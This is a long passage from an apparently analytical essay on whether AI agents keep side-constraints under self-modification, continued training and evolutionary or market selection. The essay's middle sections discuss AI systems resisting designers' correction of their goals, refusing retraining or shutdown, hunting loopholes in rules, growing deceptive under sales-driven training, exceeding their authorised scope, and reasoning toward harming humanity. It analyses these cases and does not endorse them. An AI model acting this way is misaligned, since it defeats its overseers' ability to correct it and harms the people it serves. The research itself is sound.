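But suppose the agent instead gives absolute priority to minimising the *chance* that it ever kills someone this way. The stranger's story is absurd but not quite impossible, so paying him might lower that chance very slightly. Since the agent values any such reduction above any amount of money, it will hand over everything it has. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging: someone extracts money by claiming, on almost no evidence, that something enormous is at stake. A utilitarian whose utilities have no upper limit can fall for it too, so the problem comes from unlimited stakes rather than from constraints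 as such.

The agent can't avoid this problem by assigning zero probability to its opponent dying in a boxing match, because it would then bet its whole fortune against a dollar that the opponent will survive.

Threats about what other people will do are a greater danger to an agent with a goal of preventing harm than to one with a side-constraint against causing it. If a man threatens to flatten twenty homes, a builder that subtracts one point for every home anyone destroys will give up as many as 20 points to stop him. A builder that cares only about roads, and has a side-constraint against demolishing homes itself, will give up nothing. The side-constraint does make it harder for the agent to deter threats against itself, because a robber has less to fear from someone known never to use force. But people may trust such an agent more.

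### Constraints that apply to one moment at a time

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), Carlsmith argues that advanced AI systems could have non-consequentialist motivations, which focus on the properties of an act instead of those of its outcome. An agent with a ban on lying refrains from any act that involves lying, even if it predicts that being honest now will lead it to tell five lies later.

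As in Schroeder's example of the ban on lying, the utility function that describes this agent has to change from one moment to the next. Carlsmith sees no reason why coherence theorems would rule this out, since time doesn't appear in them. An agent's preferences can change over time and still be consistent at every moment. He also thinks the size of any resulting loss matters more than whether one is possible. People who want to succeed would often do better to go to the gym or take a public speaking class than to make their preferences fit the axioms.

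He is right about the theorems. But money pumps take place over time, and in the suitcase cases an agent can lose when its judgement at 13:00 differs from its judgement at noon. An agent whose ranking keeps changing may also have a reason to interfere with its own later choices, and an agent that can rewrite itself can do so directly.

### The argument that agents preserve their goals

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that a rational system will normally protect its goals from change. A system that wants to win chess games will expect to win more of them if its future self still wants to win. So changing that goal looks bad by the standards it has when it decides.

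Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned this argument into a theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step, the agent in their model chooses an action in the world and the policy it will follow from the next step on. In a second version, it chooses its next utility function instead of its next policy. The result depends on how the agent values these changes.

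One example is a chess program that earns reward for winning. The program finds a bug in the text interface it uses to send moves that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score. A "hedonistic" agent, which judges each future by the utility function it will have at the time, would make the change because every position would then get the highest score. It would then have no reason to play well.

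An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its present function, but it doesn't realise that rewriting itself would alter how it acts. It is indifferent between rewriting itself and leaving itself alone, so it might damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent also judges by its present function, but it predicts correctly what its new self would do:

value of a change = utility now + γ × value, by the present function, of what the new self would do next

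Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives the next step relative to the current one. The realistic program predicts that a player that rated every position as satisfactory would win fewer games, so it does not change its function.

Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy by its own standards, every policy it later adopts will act equally well by those original standards. It may still rewrite itself, for example to run faster, but only in ways that do its original goal no harm. The proof needs several assumptions:

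- The agent foresees how each change would affect its later choices.
- It judges the future by its present utility function.
- It always picks the best option by that function.
- Neither its utility function nor its beliefs about the world depend on the changes it makes to itself.

The guarantee also covers only the situations that the agent reaches. It doesn't stop the chess program from tampering with the chessboard software to make it report a win. Since a realistic agent protects whatever function it starts with, it will resist if its designers made a mistake in that function and want to correct it.

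Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined what happens if the agent doesn't always pick the best option. Suppose that each of its choices can fall short of the best by up to ε. After t steps in which it can rewrite itself, the value it could lose from then on is as much as

ε ÷ γ^(t − 1)

until it reaches the most that the agent could ever get, which is 1 ÷ (1 − γ). If ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.9, that maximum is 10, and the possible loss reaches it by step 67. The loss can grow so quickly because the agent gives little weight to the distant future. A rewrite that seems to cost 0.01 today may do enormous damage many steps later.

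An agent that chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong goals does much better. If its utility function is off by at most 0.01 at each step, it can lose at most 2 × 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 0.2, and this loss doesn't grow over time. These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent would decline like this. But real agents make mistakes when choosing, so the theorem is weak evidence that they would keep their goals or constraints for long.

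### Three builders that can rewrite themselves

The utility functions in the theorem assign scores to histories, which include the agent's own actions. So once we rescale the scores, the theorem applies to a builder that loses 1,000 points for every home it ever demolishes. This builder would keep its penalty, because without it, its future self would demolish more homes and get a lower score under the current utility function.

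A filter is a harder case because it is not part of the utility function. Suppose the builder has nothing to build this year and will choose among routes A, B and C next year. It will build route C and earn 92 if it keeps its ban, or build route A and earn 100 if it deletes the ban now. Deleting the ban doesn't itself destroy any homes, so whether the builder does it depends on exactly what the ban covers.

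| Builder | What the ban covers | Deletes the ban? | Builds a separate machine without the ban? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-only | Demolishing homes now | Yes | Yes |
| Self-binding | Also, changing itself into a builder that will demolish homes | No | Yes |
| Successor-binding | Also, making or hiring others that will demolish homes | No | No |

The present-only builder has a genuine side-constraint, but not a stable one. It ranks changes to itself by the value of the project, and the ban will only reduce that value, by eight points. The argument for goal preservation gives it no reason to keep the ban, because project value is the only thing it preserves. The constraint is also unstable in an agent whose utility function changes from moment to moment. This year's function penalises demolitions this year but not next year, so a realistic agent that follows it will want to drop the ban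 before next year.

The self-binding builder keeps its ban because it takes the ban to cover rewriting itself into a demolisher. This seems to be a natural extension of the ban. If the builder spares people's homes because the owners have a claim against it, next year's owners presumably have the same claim. Someone who thinks murder is wrong would normally refuse a pill that would make them willing to commit it.

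This is still a side-constraint only if the builder wouldn't break the ban to preserve it. Suppose a hacker is about to delete the ban, after which the builder will demolish ten homes. The builder can stop him only by knocking down the cottage he is working from. A builder with a side-constraint won't do so, because the ban forbids that act and doesn't tell it to minimise demolitions. A builder that treats the ban as a goal, to demolish as few homes as possible over its lifetime, will knock down the cottage because one is fewer than ten.

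The ban remains a side-constraint only if the builder doesn't count everything that leads to a later demolition as a demolition. Carlsmith makes a similar point about the agent that tells the truth now and lies five times later. If it treated its present honesty as an act that "involves lying", it might have no permitted option. If the builder in the hacker case counted demolitions that broadly, it would be forbidden both to knock down the cottage and to leave it alone. The ban therefore has to distinguish between the builder rewriting itself and failing to stop someone else from rewriting it.

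The self-binding builder could still order a second machine with no ban and let it do the work. This may be no different from rewriting itself. D'Alessandro, in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, compares a modified AI system to a person after brain surgery. If you knew that surgery would turn you into a murderous sadist, you would probably feel responsible for preventing that person's crimes. A copy is less clearly the same agent, but he suggests a system might feel responsible for its copies as a parent does for a child. Carlsmith thinks creating a successor to break one's rules is another kind of misbehaviour, and that training good enough to prevent the other kinds would plausibly prevent this one too.

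A rule that also binds the builder's successors is still a side-constraint if it limits only what the builder makes and whom it hires. If the builder also aimed to minimise the number of unconstrained machines, the rule would have become a goal, and the builder would have a reason to sabotage its rivals' machines. The wider rule also brings back the problem of risk. Any contractor might knock down a house by mistake, and any apprentice might later work for a ruthless firm, so a rule that forbade even the smallest chance of this would stop the builder from hiring or teaching anyone.

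A constraint can therefore survive self-modification without becoming a goal, but only if someone specifies that it covers the agent's future selves and successors.

### The search for a permitted substitute

A constraint that the agent never removes may still fail if the agent finds a way round it. People who work on AI safety call this the problem of the nearest unblocked neighbour. If a system is trying hard to reach a goal and a rule blocks the best route, the system will look for the next best one, which may be nearly as harmful. Barrington gives the example of an AI system that is banned from killing but makes people so miserable that they kill themselves. A digital assistant that must ask its owner before doing anything unusual could also get round its rule. If it is persuasive enough, it can word each request so that the owner agrees, and the rule no longer protects the owner.

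According to Carlsmith, the danger depends heavily on how many routes to taking over the world are open to a system. A ban on lying does little to stop a system that has a thousand routes, most of which don't involve lying. Even a system that perfectly followed human ideals of virtue might then find a virtuous way to take over. But if its environment already blocks most routes, a system might have no easy substitute for those its motivations rule out.

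Byrnes thinks that an AI system might apply its intelligence to the constraint itself, and that people tend to wrongly picture the system grudgingly following a rule while searching for loopholes. An honest person who thinks of a technically true but misleading statement notices that it is misleading and doesn't say it. Similarly, if the part of the system that checks plans is as clever as the part that makes them, it can recognise the loopholes that the other part finds.

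This is a good reply, but an agent that looks for the spirit of a rule by asking what the rule is for may find cases where breaking it would serve that purpose better. It would then be treating the constraint as a goal again. To avoid this, the agent has to ask what the rule is meant to forbid, without going on to ask what would best promote the rule's purpose.

Carlsmith compares picking out a cat from a set of unfamiliar pictures with creating the most cat-like image possible. A program with a slightly odd concept of a cat might do fine at the first task and still produce something very strange at the second, because it would push its concept to an extreme. He thinks constraints are more like the first task. An honest person checks that what she is doing is honest enough and then decides on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest act available. So a system that cared about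 "schmonesty", a concept that differs from honesty only in unusual cases, might still be safe in practice.

But the comparison works less well if the same system is also pursuing some other end as hard as it can. Its planner will favour the plans that best serve that end among those it classifies as honest, and some of those will be misclassified. This is like repeatedly showing the program pictures designed to fool it. Carlsmith concedes in a footnote that small errors are a real problem when a constraint has to restrain a separate drive of this kind, which is what side-constraints usually do. He is more hopeful about systems that pursue an end only because someone has told them to. If such a system's concept of following instructions breaks down in an unfamiliar situation, its pursuit of the end may break down too, which would make it less useful but not necessarily dangerous.

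Carlsmith also doubts that the constraints should be absolute, because of the familiar problem with tiny risks. His current best guess is that they should have finite weight, enough to outweigh the attractions of power but not so much that the system becomes useless. They are then more like the builder's penalty than a filter, except that they penalise what the agent does now. An agent can also break such a constraint without finding a loophole, if it wants something enough.

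### Training that continues

An agent can also lose its constraint without choosing to. Suppose a company trains a system to be honest, then continues training it on the profits of the businesses it runs and the results of its sales calls. This training rewards any small deception that makes a sale and goes unnoticed. Over millions of calls, the system may become less honest, or develop an idea of honesty that permits the deceptions that make sales. Nobody has money-pumped this system and it has not rewritten itself, so neither the fewer-options argument nor the theorem about goals applies.

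Barrington's proposal to punish unacceptable risks even when they turn out well would help, because training would then keep reinforcing the constraint. He also thinks constraints are more durable than the obvious alternative of giving the system a false belief. Suppose we want a system never to replace humanity with beings that are better at turning resources into happiness. We could train it to believe that human lives are worth more than any number of such beings. But a system that learns will keep finding evidence against a false belief. If we make the belief too strong for evidence to shift, the system will draw other false conclusions from it, such as that human DNA is what makes a life valuable. A system with a duty not to replace humanity doesn't need the false belief, because it can accept that the other beings would be happier and still refuse.

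This argument shows that learning more facts need not weaken a constraint, but it doesn't rule out that rewards will. Carlsmith hopes developers can limit capability increases to settings where systems have no dangerous options, test the systems thoroughly at each new level of capability, and keep checking samples of their work after release. He adds that customers who want a system to pursue long-term results will usually also want it to follow their other instructions. Much depends on whether developers can detect violations, and honesty is much harder to measure than profit. Competing companies may also be unwilling to test as slowly as this requires.

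Making a constraint stable can conflict with keeping a system open to correction. A self-binding agent that refuses to become a violator might also refuse to let its developers retrain it, if it expected the new version to violate the ban. Barrington proposes adding duties to comply with a shutdown and not to interfere with the button that triggers it. The system may prefer that nobody presses the button, but it must not do anything to prevent it. He accepts that the system will have a motive to look for loopholes in these duties too, so developers would have to specify them precisely and train the system properly to follow them.

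### Stable rules can be dangerous

D'Alessandro warns that a system could keep respectable moral rules and be dangerous because of them. Many deontologists accept that it is wrong to harm people unless the benefits are much greater than the harm. Having a child creates someone who will feel both pain and pleasure. If causing these counts as harming and benefiting the child, and if the pleasures of a typical life aren't much greater than the pains, then having children is wrong.

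Suppose a powerful AI system accepts this argument and expects people to use it to settle other galaxies, which would bring at least 10²³ people into existence. If it wants to minimise its own future violations, it might decide to kill or disable the roughly ten billion people alive now. The builder that knocks down the hacker's cottage follows the same reasoning on a much smaller scale. D'Alessandro notes that Cote is not the only philosopher who defends a duty of this kind.

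A system with a true side-constraint wouldn't kill anyone for this reason. But it could still use any means its rules allowed, such as persuading a small group of leaders that people should stop having children. A superhumanly persuasive system might not need to lie to do this, and it is hard to say where rational persuasion ends and manipulation begins.

D'Alessandro also discusses an argument by the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill that deontologists should do as little as possible. Almost anything we do slightly changes when people conceive children, and therefore which people will exist. Many of those people will suffer or cause suffering, so even a trip to the shops causes a great deal of harm in the long run. D'Alessandro endorses Charlotte Unruh's response that if an act doesn't raise anyone's prior risk of harm, the reason against doing the harm is no stronger than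 the reason against allowing it. Without some limit like this, a ban on needless harm could forbid almost everything.

D'Alessandro argues that adding an absolute ban on catastrophes is not an easy way to make a moral theory safe, because the ban runs into the usual problems with risk. If the ban applies above some probability of harm, it also gives the system no basis for choosing between two forbidden acts, such as causing a thousand deaths and causing human extinction. Barrington's rounding rule does rank those two, but D'Alessandro is right that no account of absolute bans has won wide acceptance.

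His scenarios all involve a system that applies a theory literally and is very confident in it. He points out that most people who discovered that their moral theory recommended ending humanity would conclude that the theory was flawed. The scenarios also depend on very broad duties. A ban on demolishing homes without the owners' consent doesn't apply to having children. Narrow constraints like this are less likely to have terrible implications, but they also protect people from fewer harms.

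### AI systems with explicit constraints

The constitution that Anthropic published in 2026 for its Claude models includes a set of "hard constraints". They forbid Claude from taking certain actions but don't give it the goal of preventing others from taking them, so as written they are side-constraints in Nozick's sense. A trained model may or may not actually treat them as a filter.

Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, tested how well a small language model picks up an ethical outlook. They began with a helpful version of Mistral-7B that had no safety training. They wrote four constitutions, based on Kantian deontology, consequentialism, virtue ethics and subordination to humans. A larger model used each constitution to criticise and rewrite answers to harmful requests. They then trained the small model on 500 of the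 rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. The harmful requests were of many kinds in the "broad" versions, and concerned only harassment or only illegal acts in the "narrow" ones.

More than 90% of the original model's answers to a standard set of harmful requests were unsafe. Every constitution reduced that share, and even the worst narrowly trained model gave unsafe answers about 56 percentage points less often than the original. With broad training, the deontological model was about as safe as the consequentialist one, and the virtue model was safer than both. After narrow training on harassment, the consequentialist model was the safest overall, but the deontological and virtue models did better on requests for misinformation, which the researchers had excluded from the narrow training on illegal acts.

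The researchers also gave the models 360 statements about ethics and asked whether they would say each one. The deontological models tended to agree with statements about following moral rules regardless of the consequences, and they agreed with utilitarian statements less than any of the other models. This was true even of the models whose safety examples all came from one narrow category. So the training seems to have taught them something about a particular ethical view, not just general good behaviour.

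This is decent evidence that a constitution can affect how a model behaves in situations its training didn't cover. But the study measured refusals and stated beliefs. The models had no long-term project that a violation would have advanced, no chance to hire someone else to commit it, and no access to their own code. A model can agree that it has a duty to follow moral rules and still break them halfway through a difficult task.

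There are already signs that this happens with instructions, as in the shutdown experiment by Schlatter and colleagues. In 2026, developers also reported several cases of AI agents exceeding their authorised scope. We can't tell from these cases how stable a well-trained constraint would be, because an agent that exceeds its scope may have found a loophole, given the limit too little weight, or never had a constraint.

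## Whether natural and market selection favour maximisers or constrained agents

An agent that keeps its constraint through every trade and every chance to rewrite itself can still die out. In biology, fitness is how many descendants an organism leaves relative to others, and a firm's closest equivalent is its growth rate. Neither has much to do with how well the agent does by its own standards. For example, a monk who prefers celibacy to having a family can satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory while leaving no children.

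Natural selection favours whatever behaviour leads to more copies or faster growth, whether that behaviour comes from calculation, habit or a rule. It therefore doesn't favour utility maximisers as such.

### Does competition leave only maximisers?

Many economists have argued that competition makes firms behave like profit maximisers. In a famous version of this argument from the 1950s, Milton Friedman compared firms to the leaves of a tree, which are densest where there is most sunlight, as if each leaf had worked out the best position. He argued that a firm whose habits happen to bring in the highest returns will prosper and expand. A firm with worse habits will lose resources, and can last only if outsiders keep supplying more. Friedman concluded that economists can predict what firms do by assuming that they maximise expected returns, whatever the owners think they are doing.

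The economist Armen Alchian made a weaker claim than Friedman in an earlier article, *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He wrote that the mark of a survivor is "realized positive profits, not maximum profits". A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, all of which may fall short of maximum profits. People still often read Friedman's claim into the article. *One analogy can hide another* (2009) notes that mainstream economists admire it as a defence of maximisation, while evolutionary economists admire it for reviving their approach.

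Alchian also thinks that firms cannot follow the instruction "maximise profit" when the future is uncertain. If one plan has a higher average profit and another has a smaller risk of a large loss, neither is the maximum. Firms instead copy rules that seem to have worked for others, and sometimes find better ones by copying inaccurately. If the oldest builder in town never demolishes homes, younger firms might adopt that rule without knowing whether it contributed to the builder's success.

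A firm's long life is weak evidence that it maximises anything, because it may have survived by luck. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they have picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Before long, the only people still moving are on that road, and they look wise. He also borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair stops when the player who won the first toss is no longer ahead. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years.

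Suppose the builder that won't demolish homes and its rival start out the same size and reinvest all their profits, but the builder earns 9.2% a year on its capital and the rival earns 10%. The constrained builder makes a profit every year, which is all that Alchian's test requires, but after a century it is only about half the size of its rival. If land and customers are scarce, the rival may eventually drive it out of business, as Friedman would expect. But if the rival's owners spend a fifth of their profits on themselves, the rival grows by only 8% a year and falls behind.

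### A coherent way to go broke

Maximising expected utility doesn't protect an agent from ruin either. Suppose a gambler can bet repeatedly on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. She wins as much as she staked if it lands heads, and loses her stake otherwise.

If she maximises her expected wealth, she stakes everything on every toss, because each dollar she stakes returns $1.20 on average. After ten tosses her expected wealth is about six times what she started with, but she has a 99.4% chance of having nothing and a 0.6% chance of having 1,024 times her starting wealth. If a million gamblers did this with separate coins, about 6,000 would still have money after ten tosses, and probably none would after thirty.

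If she stakes a fraction f of her money each time, its long-run growth rate per toss is

g = 0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

The best fraction to stake is a fifth, which makes her money grow by about 2% per toss. After a hundred tosses with sixty heads, she has about 7.5 times her original money. If she stakes 40% each time, she slowly loses money. The engineer John Kelly published this way of choosing bets in 1956.

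The gambler who stakes a fifth is also maximising expected utility, with the logarithm of her wealth as her utility. Both gamblers are therefore coherent, so coherence does not explain why one survives and the other doesn't. A third gambler wants as much expected wealth as possible but has a strict rule against staking more than a fifth of what she has. She will stake exactly a fifth every time and do just as well as the gambler who maximises log wealth. Like the builder's ban, her rule is a filter, and it prevents the ruin that her utility function would otherwise lead her to. The rule protects only her, but it shows that a constraint can increase an agent's fitness when the agent's goal is a poor guide to survival.

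### Which traders survive in a market

Economists have also modelled selection among traders. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) studied economies with complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible event. They found that whether a trader survives depends entirely on their beliefs and their discount factor, the weight they give to the next period compared with the present one. If a trader doesn't survive, their share of total consumption shrinks towards zero. Alvaro Sandroni had shown in 2000 that, among equally patient traders, those with the most accurate predictions survive.

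In the simplest case, each trader has a survival index:

index = ln(discount factor) − error in beliefs

A trader vanishes if another trader has a higher index. Suppose an event has a 60% chance in each period, and a trader thinks the chance is 50%. The standard measure of this error is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5), or about 0.02. A trader with accurate beliefs and a discount factor of 0.95 will drive the mistaken trader out unless the mistaken trader's discount factor is at least about 0.97. A more patient agent saves more, and this can make up for a false belief.

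Attitudes to risk determined how the gamblers fared, but they don't appear in the index because the model assumes that everybody dislikes risk enough never to stake their last dollar. With incomplete markets, the traders' utility functions can affect who survives, and the claim that markets select for accurate beliefs fails. In a later paper, Blume and Easley showed that the conditions for survival in these models are necessary but not sufficient.

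Even where market selection works, it may not help the market as a whole. Massari points out in *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* that when only the most accurate trader survives, the market loses the benefit of different traders' opposite mistakes averaging out.

Every trader in these models maximises expected utility from the start, so the models can show which maximisers last but not how maximisers would do against other kinds of agent. They therefore don't support the view that only maximisers survive, though they are sometimes taken to. They also leave out traders that refuse certain deals on principle. Still, they suggest that an agent can forgo some profit and survive if it saves more than its rivals or predicts better.

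### Preferences that pay because others know about them

The way a coin lands doesn't depend on who bets on it. But most agents deal with other agents, whose behaviour depends on what they expect the first agent to do, so an agent can sometimes make more money if it wants something other than profit.

In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed the indirect evolutionary approach to studying this question. Agents choose rationally according to their own preferences, but money, food or some other material payoff determines whose preferences spread. The model therefore treats an agent's utility and its fitness as separate quantities.

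For example, suppose two quarries have no costs and sell stone at a price per tonne of 12 minus the total tonnes they sell. If both owners care only about profit, each sells 4 tonnes at a price of 4 and earns 16. Now suppose the first owner is proud of selling a lot of stone, and values each tonne sold as if it brought in an extra 3.

| Owners | First quarry's profit | Second quarry's profit |
|---|---|---|
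| Both care only about profit | 16 | 16 |
| The first is proud, and the second knows it | 18 | 9 |
| The first is proud, and the second doesn't know it | 13.75 | 10 |
| Both are proud, and both know it | 10 | 10 |

If the second owner knows about the first owner's pride, he cuts his sales to 3 tonnes to stop the price from collapsing. The proud owner sells 6 tonnes and earns more than she would have by aiming at profit. If he doesn't know, he keeps selling 4 tonnes, and she earns less than she would have by aiming at profit.

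Aviad Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel proved a general result of this kind in *What to Maximize If You Must* (2007). In almost every game, for almost any way a player's preferences could depart from its material payoffs, some degree of that departure benefits the player. Selection therefore doesn't lead to a population that simply maximises material payoffs. The result requires other players to have some information about the player's preferences.

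This is a serious problem for the idea that evolution produces pure maximisers of fitness, but it gives the constraint thesis little support, because the players with distorted preferences are still maximising a utility function. The distortion that benefits a player can also harm others, as when the proud owner gains by nearly halving her rival's profit.

In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya examined how much depends on what others can observe. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each agent therefore gets more by defecting, whatever the other does.

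Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya showed that when agents can see each other's preferences, only an efficient outcome can be stable under selection, which in this game means mutual cooperation. When they can't, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent gets as much as it can given what the other does. In this game, that means mutual defection. With a few exceptions, the results also hold when agents can almost always or almost never see each other's preferences.

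Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull found in 2013 that a kind of morality can evolve even when preferences are invisible, if agents tend to meet others of their own type. They called the agent that evolves *Homo moralis*. It maximises a mixture of its actual payoff and the payoff it would get if the other agent acted in the same way:

utility = (1 − κ) × actual payoff + κ × payoff if the other did the same

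Selection favours a value of κ equal to the index of assortativity, which measures how much more likely an agent is to meet its own type than an agent of the other type is to meet that type. If agents meet at random, the index is zero and selection favours ordinary selfishness. In the game above, when the other agent cooperates, *Homo moralis* gets a utility of 2 from cooperating and 3 − 2κ from defecting, so it prefers to cooperate only if κ is above a half. The same is true when the other agent defects. Full siblings have an index of a half, so selection favours a κ that leaves them indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

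*Homo moralis* cares about the kind of act it performs as well as the result, so its utility function cannot be over world states alone. But it considers only its own payoffs, so the formula does not require it to spare a bystander.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The philosopher David Gauthier, who defended keeping to a plan in the toxin puzzle, argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that agents do better if they are disposed to cooperate. In his terms, a straightforward maximiser always does whatever gets it the most, so it defects in the game above. A constrained maximiser cooperates when it expects the other agent to cooperate, even though it could get 3 by defecting, and otherwise defects.

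Constrained maximisers would do better than others if they could always recognise each other, and no better if they never could. Gauthier thought people are "translucent", meaning somewhere in between. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one into cooperating.

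A constrained agent meets another with probability r. It then gets 2 if they recognise each other and 1 if they don't, or 1 + p on average. With probability 1 − r, it meets a straightforward maximiser and gets 0 if it is fooled and 1 otherwise, or 1 − q on average. Its expected payoff is

r(1 + p) + (1 − r)(1 − q) = 1 + rp − (1 − r)q

A straightforward maximiser gets 3 when it fools a constrained agent and 1 in every other case, so its expected payoff is 1 + 2rq. Comparing the two, constrained agents do better when

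p/q > (1 + r)/r

| Share of constrained agents | How many times larger than q must p be? |
|---|---|
| 1% | More than 101 |
| 10% | More than 11 |
| 50% | More than 3 |
| Nearly 100% | More than about 2 |

Suppose p is 0.9 and q is 0.2. If half the population is constrained, constrained agents get 1.35 on average and straightforward maximisers get 1.2. If only a tenth is constrained, constrained agents get 0.91 and maximisers get 1.04. Constrained agents do better and become more common when they make up more than about 29% of the population, and they die out when they make up less. Selection can therefore preserve constraints that are already widespread much more easily than it can spread rare ones.

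Gauthier was mainly arguing about which disposition it is rational to choose, but the same calculation applies to natural selection if the more successful type has more offspring. The calculation holds p and q fixed, though, and straightforward maximisers gain by getting better at pretending to be constrained. If practice raises q from 0.2 to 0.5 in the example, p/q falls to 1.8 and constrained agents do worse at every value of r.

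A constrained maximiser also has no general objection to exploiting people. The philosopher Peter Danielson later described an agent that cooperates only with those who would otherwise refuse to cooperate with it. Because it exploits unconditional cooperators, it does even better than Gauthier's agent when any are present.

### Frank on commitment

The economist Robert Frank, in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), explained how constrained agents might recognise each other. He thought emotions such as guilt and anger commit people to acts that are against their interests at the time. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating won't cheat even when nobody is looking. Someone known to fly into a rage when robbed is a poor target, because they would chase the thief even if that cost more than the goods are worth. These emotions are useful only if other people can detect them, and Frank argued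 that blushing, facial expressions and tone of voice are hard to fake.

In his model, people have to make an effort to read the signs. Suppose that inspecting potential partners closely enough to avoid all the defectors lowers a cooperator's payoff by 0.5. With Gauthier's payoffs, a cooperator that inspects gets 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. A cooperator that trusts everybody gets 2 when it meets another cooperator and 0 otherwise, so it gets 2r on average, where r is the proportion of cooperators in the population. Inspecting therefore gives a higher payoff only while fewer than 75% of the population are cooperators. Below that level, cooperators inspect, avoid the defectors and do better than them. Above it, cooperators stop inspecting and defectors do well again, so the population settles at about three cooperators to one defector.

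In Frank's model, unlike in Gauthier's, honest and dishonest agents continue to coexist, because the more honest people there are, the less carefully anyone checks whether others are honest.

Frank's agents also offer a good reply to the worry that a constrained agent is easy to exploit. The builder that paid a man to remove his cabin from route C had a ban but no temper, which might have deterred him. But a temper is a commitment to do harm, so selection for visible commitments could favour revenge as well as restraint.

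### Whom people trust

Gauthier's and Frank's models predict that people will look for partners whose principles they can rely on. Psychologists have tested whether a refusal to harm one person to save several counts as such a principle.

In five studies, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, told participants how someone had judged a moral dilemma of this kind. Participants rated people who rejected the harm as more moral and trustworthy, preferred them as partners, and trusted them more in economic games. In a typical trust game, one player decides how much money to hand to a partner, the experimenter multiplies it, and the partner decides how much to give back. Everett and colleagues suggest that people may have evolved deontological intuitions because others chose partners who had them.

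The basic finding seems solid. FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication, by Bostyn and Roets in 2017. *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (2023) describes the earlier evidence as consistent but concludes that there are exceptions.

It is less clear why people have this preference. Unlike most people, utilitarians will harm one person to save several, and they give strangers the same weight as friends. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett, Faber and colleagues, 2018) examined these two differences separately in four studies with 2,086 participants. People clearly preferred partners who rejected the harm, and trusted them with more money. They had a weaker preference for partners who favoured those close to them, and only when choosing a friend or spouse, not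 a political leader. So people distrust utilitarians partly because they are willing to do harm, and not only because they lack loyalty.

In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asked Molly Crockett whether people like deontology or just trustworthiness. She answered that we can't see what other people value, so we infer their trustworthiness from the judgements they make. Consistent with this, Scientific American reports a 2013 result that even people who thought it was right to throw a dying man overboard to keep a life raft afloat judged that someone who did it lacked empathy and integrity. David Pizarro, quoted by Newswise, says we like people with deontological rules because the rules emphasise respect for what others want, not because the people are sticklers. If so, a builder who refuses to demolish homes *without the owners'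 consent* should earn more trust than one who refuses all demolition.

However, the builder earns 92 on each road and its rival earns 100, so trust would have to win the builder about 109 contracts for every 100 the rival gets. The experiments don't show whether a reputation for restraint wins that much extra work outside the laboratory, or whether it helped our ancestors to have more children. They also measured reactions to what people said about a dilemma, and anyone can say that they would never push somebody off a bridge. If enough untrustworthy people said this, it would stop being a useful signal.

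### A simulation with hunter-gatherers

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, let a language model, GPT-5-mini, make the decisions of agents in a simulated hunter-gatherer society. Each run started with eight agents, two of each type:

- Universal agents help everybody and never rob or fight, even when others exploit them.
- Reciprocal agents help those who treat them well in return.
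- Kin-focused agents help only their relatives.
- Selfish agents help nobody, including their own children.

Agents lose health over time and regain it by gathering plants or hunting. Hunting restores more health, but it usually takes about four agents to kill an animal quickly. Agents can also send messages, share health, rob and fight. Healthy adults can have children, who inherit their type. The researchers recorded which types still had living members after 80 steps.

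| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with plenty of food | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to communicate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Universal agents survived in twelve of the twenty runs and selfish agents in four. Zhou and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that selection consistently favours cooperation and strongly disfavours selfishness. In the baseline, reciprocal agents survived no more often than selfish ones, and the kin-focused agents, who care nothing for outsiders, did best. The kin-focused agents also came first most often when the researchers repeated the baseline with two other language models. Each setting other than the baseline had only four runs, so a difference between two survivals and three is very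 weak evidence.

The reasons different types failed are more informative than the totals. When food was scarce, selfish agents saw each other as competitors and attacked first, and other agents left them out of hunting parties. In every setting but the last, agents could see each other's types and were told that these types reliably determined behaviour. In Gauthier's terms, p was close to 1 and q close to 0, which is about as favourable to constrained agents as possible.

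But universal agents survived every run in which the types were hidden. Zhou and colleagues explain that an agent that never does anything hostile is hard to mistake for an enemy, while reciprocal agents sometimes misjudged one another. This is an argument for an unconditional ban on violence, because an agent that never harms anyone doesn't have to convince others that it can judge who deserves harm.

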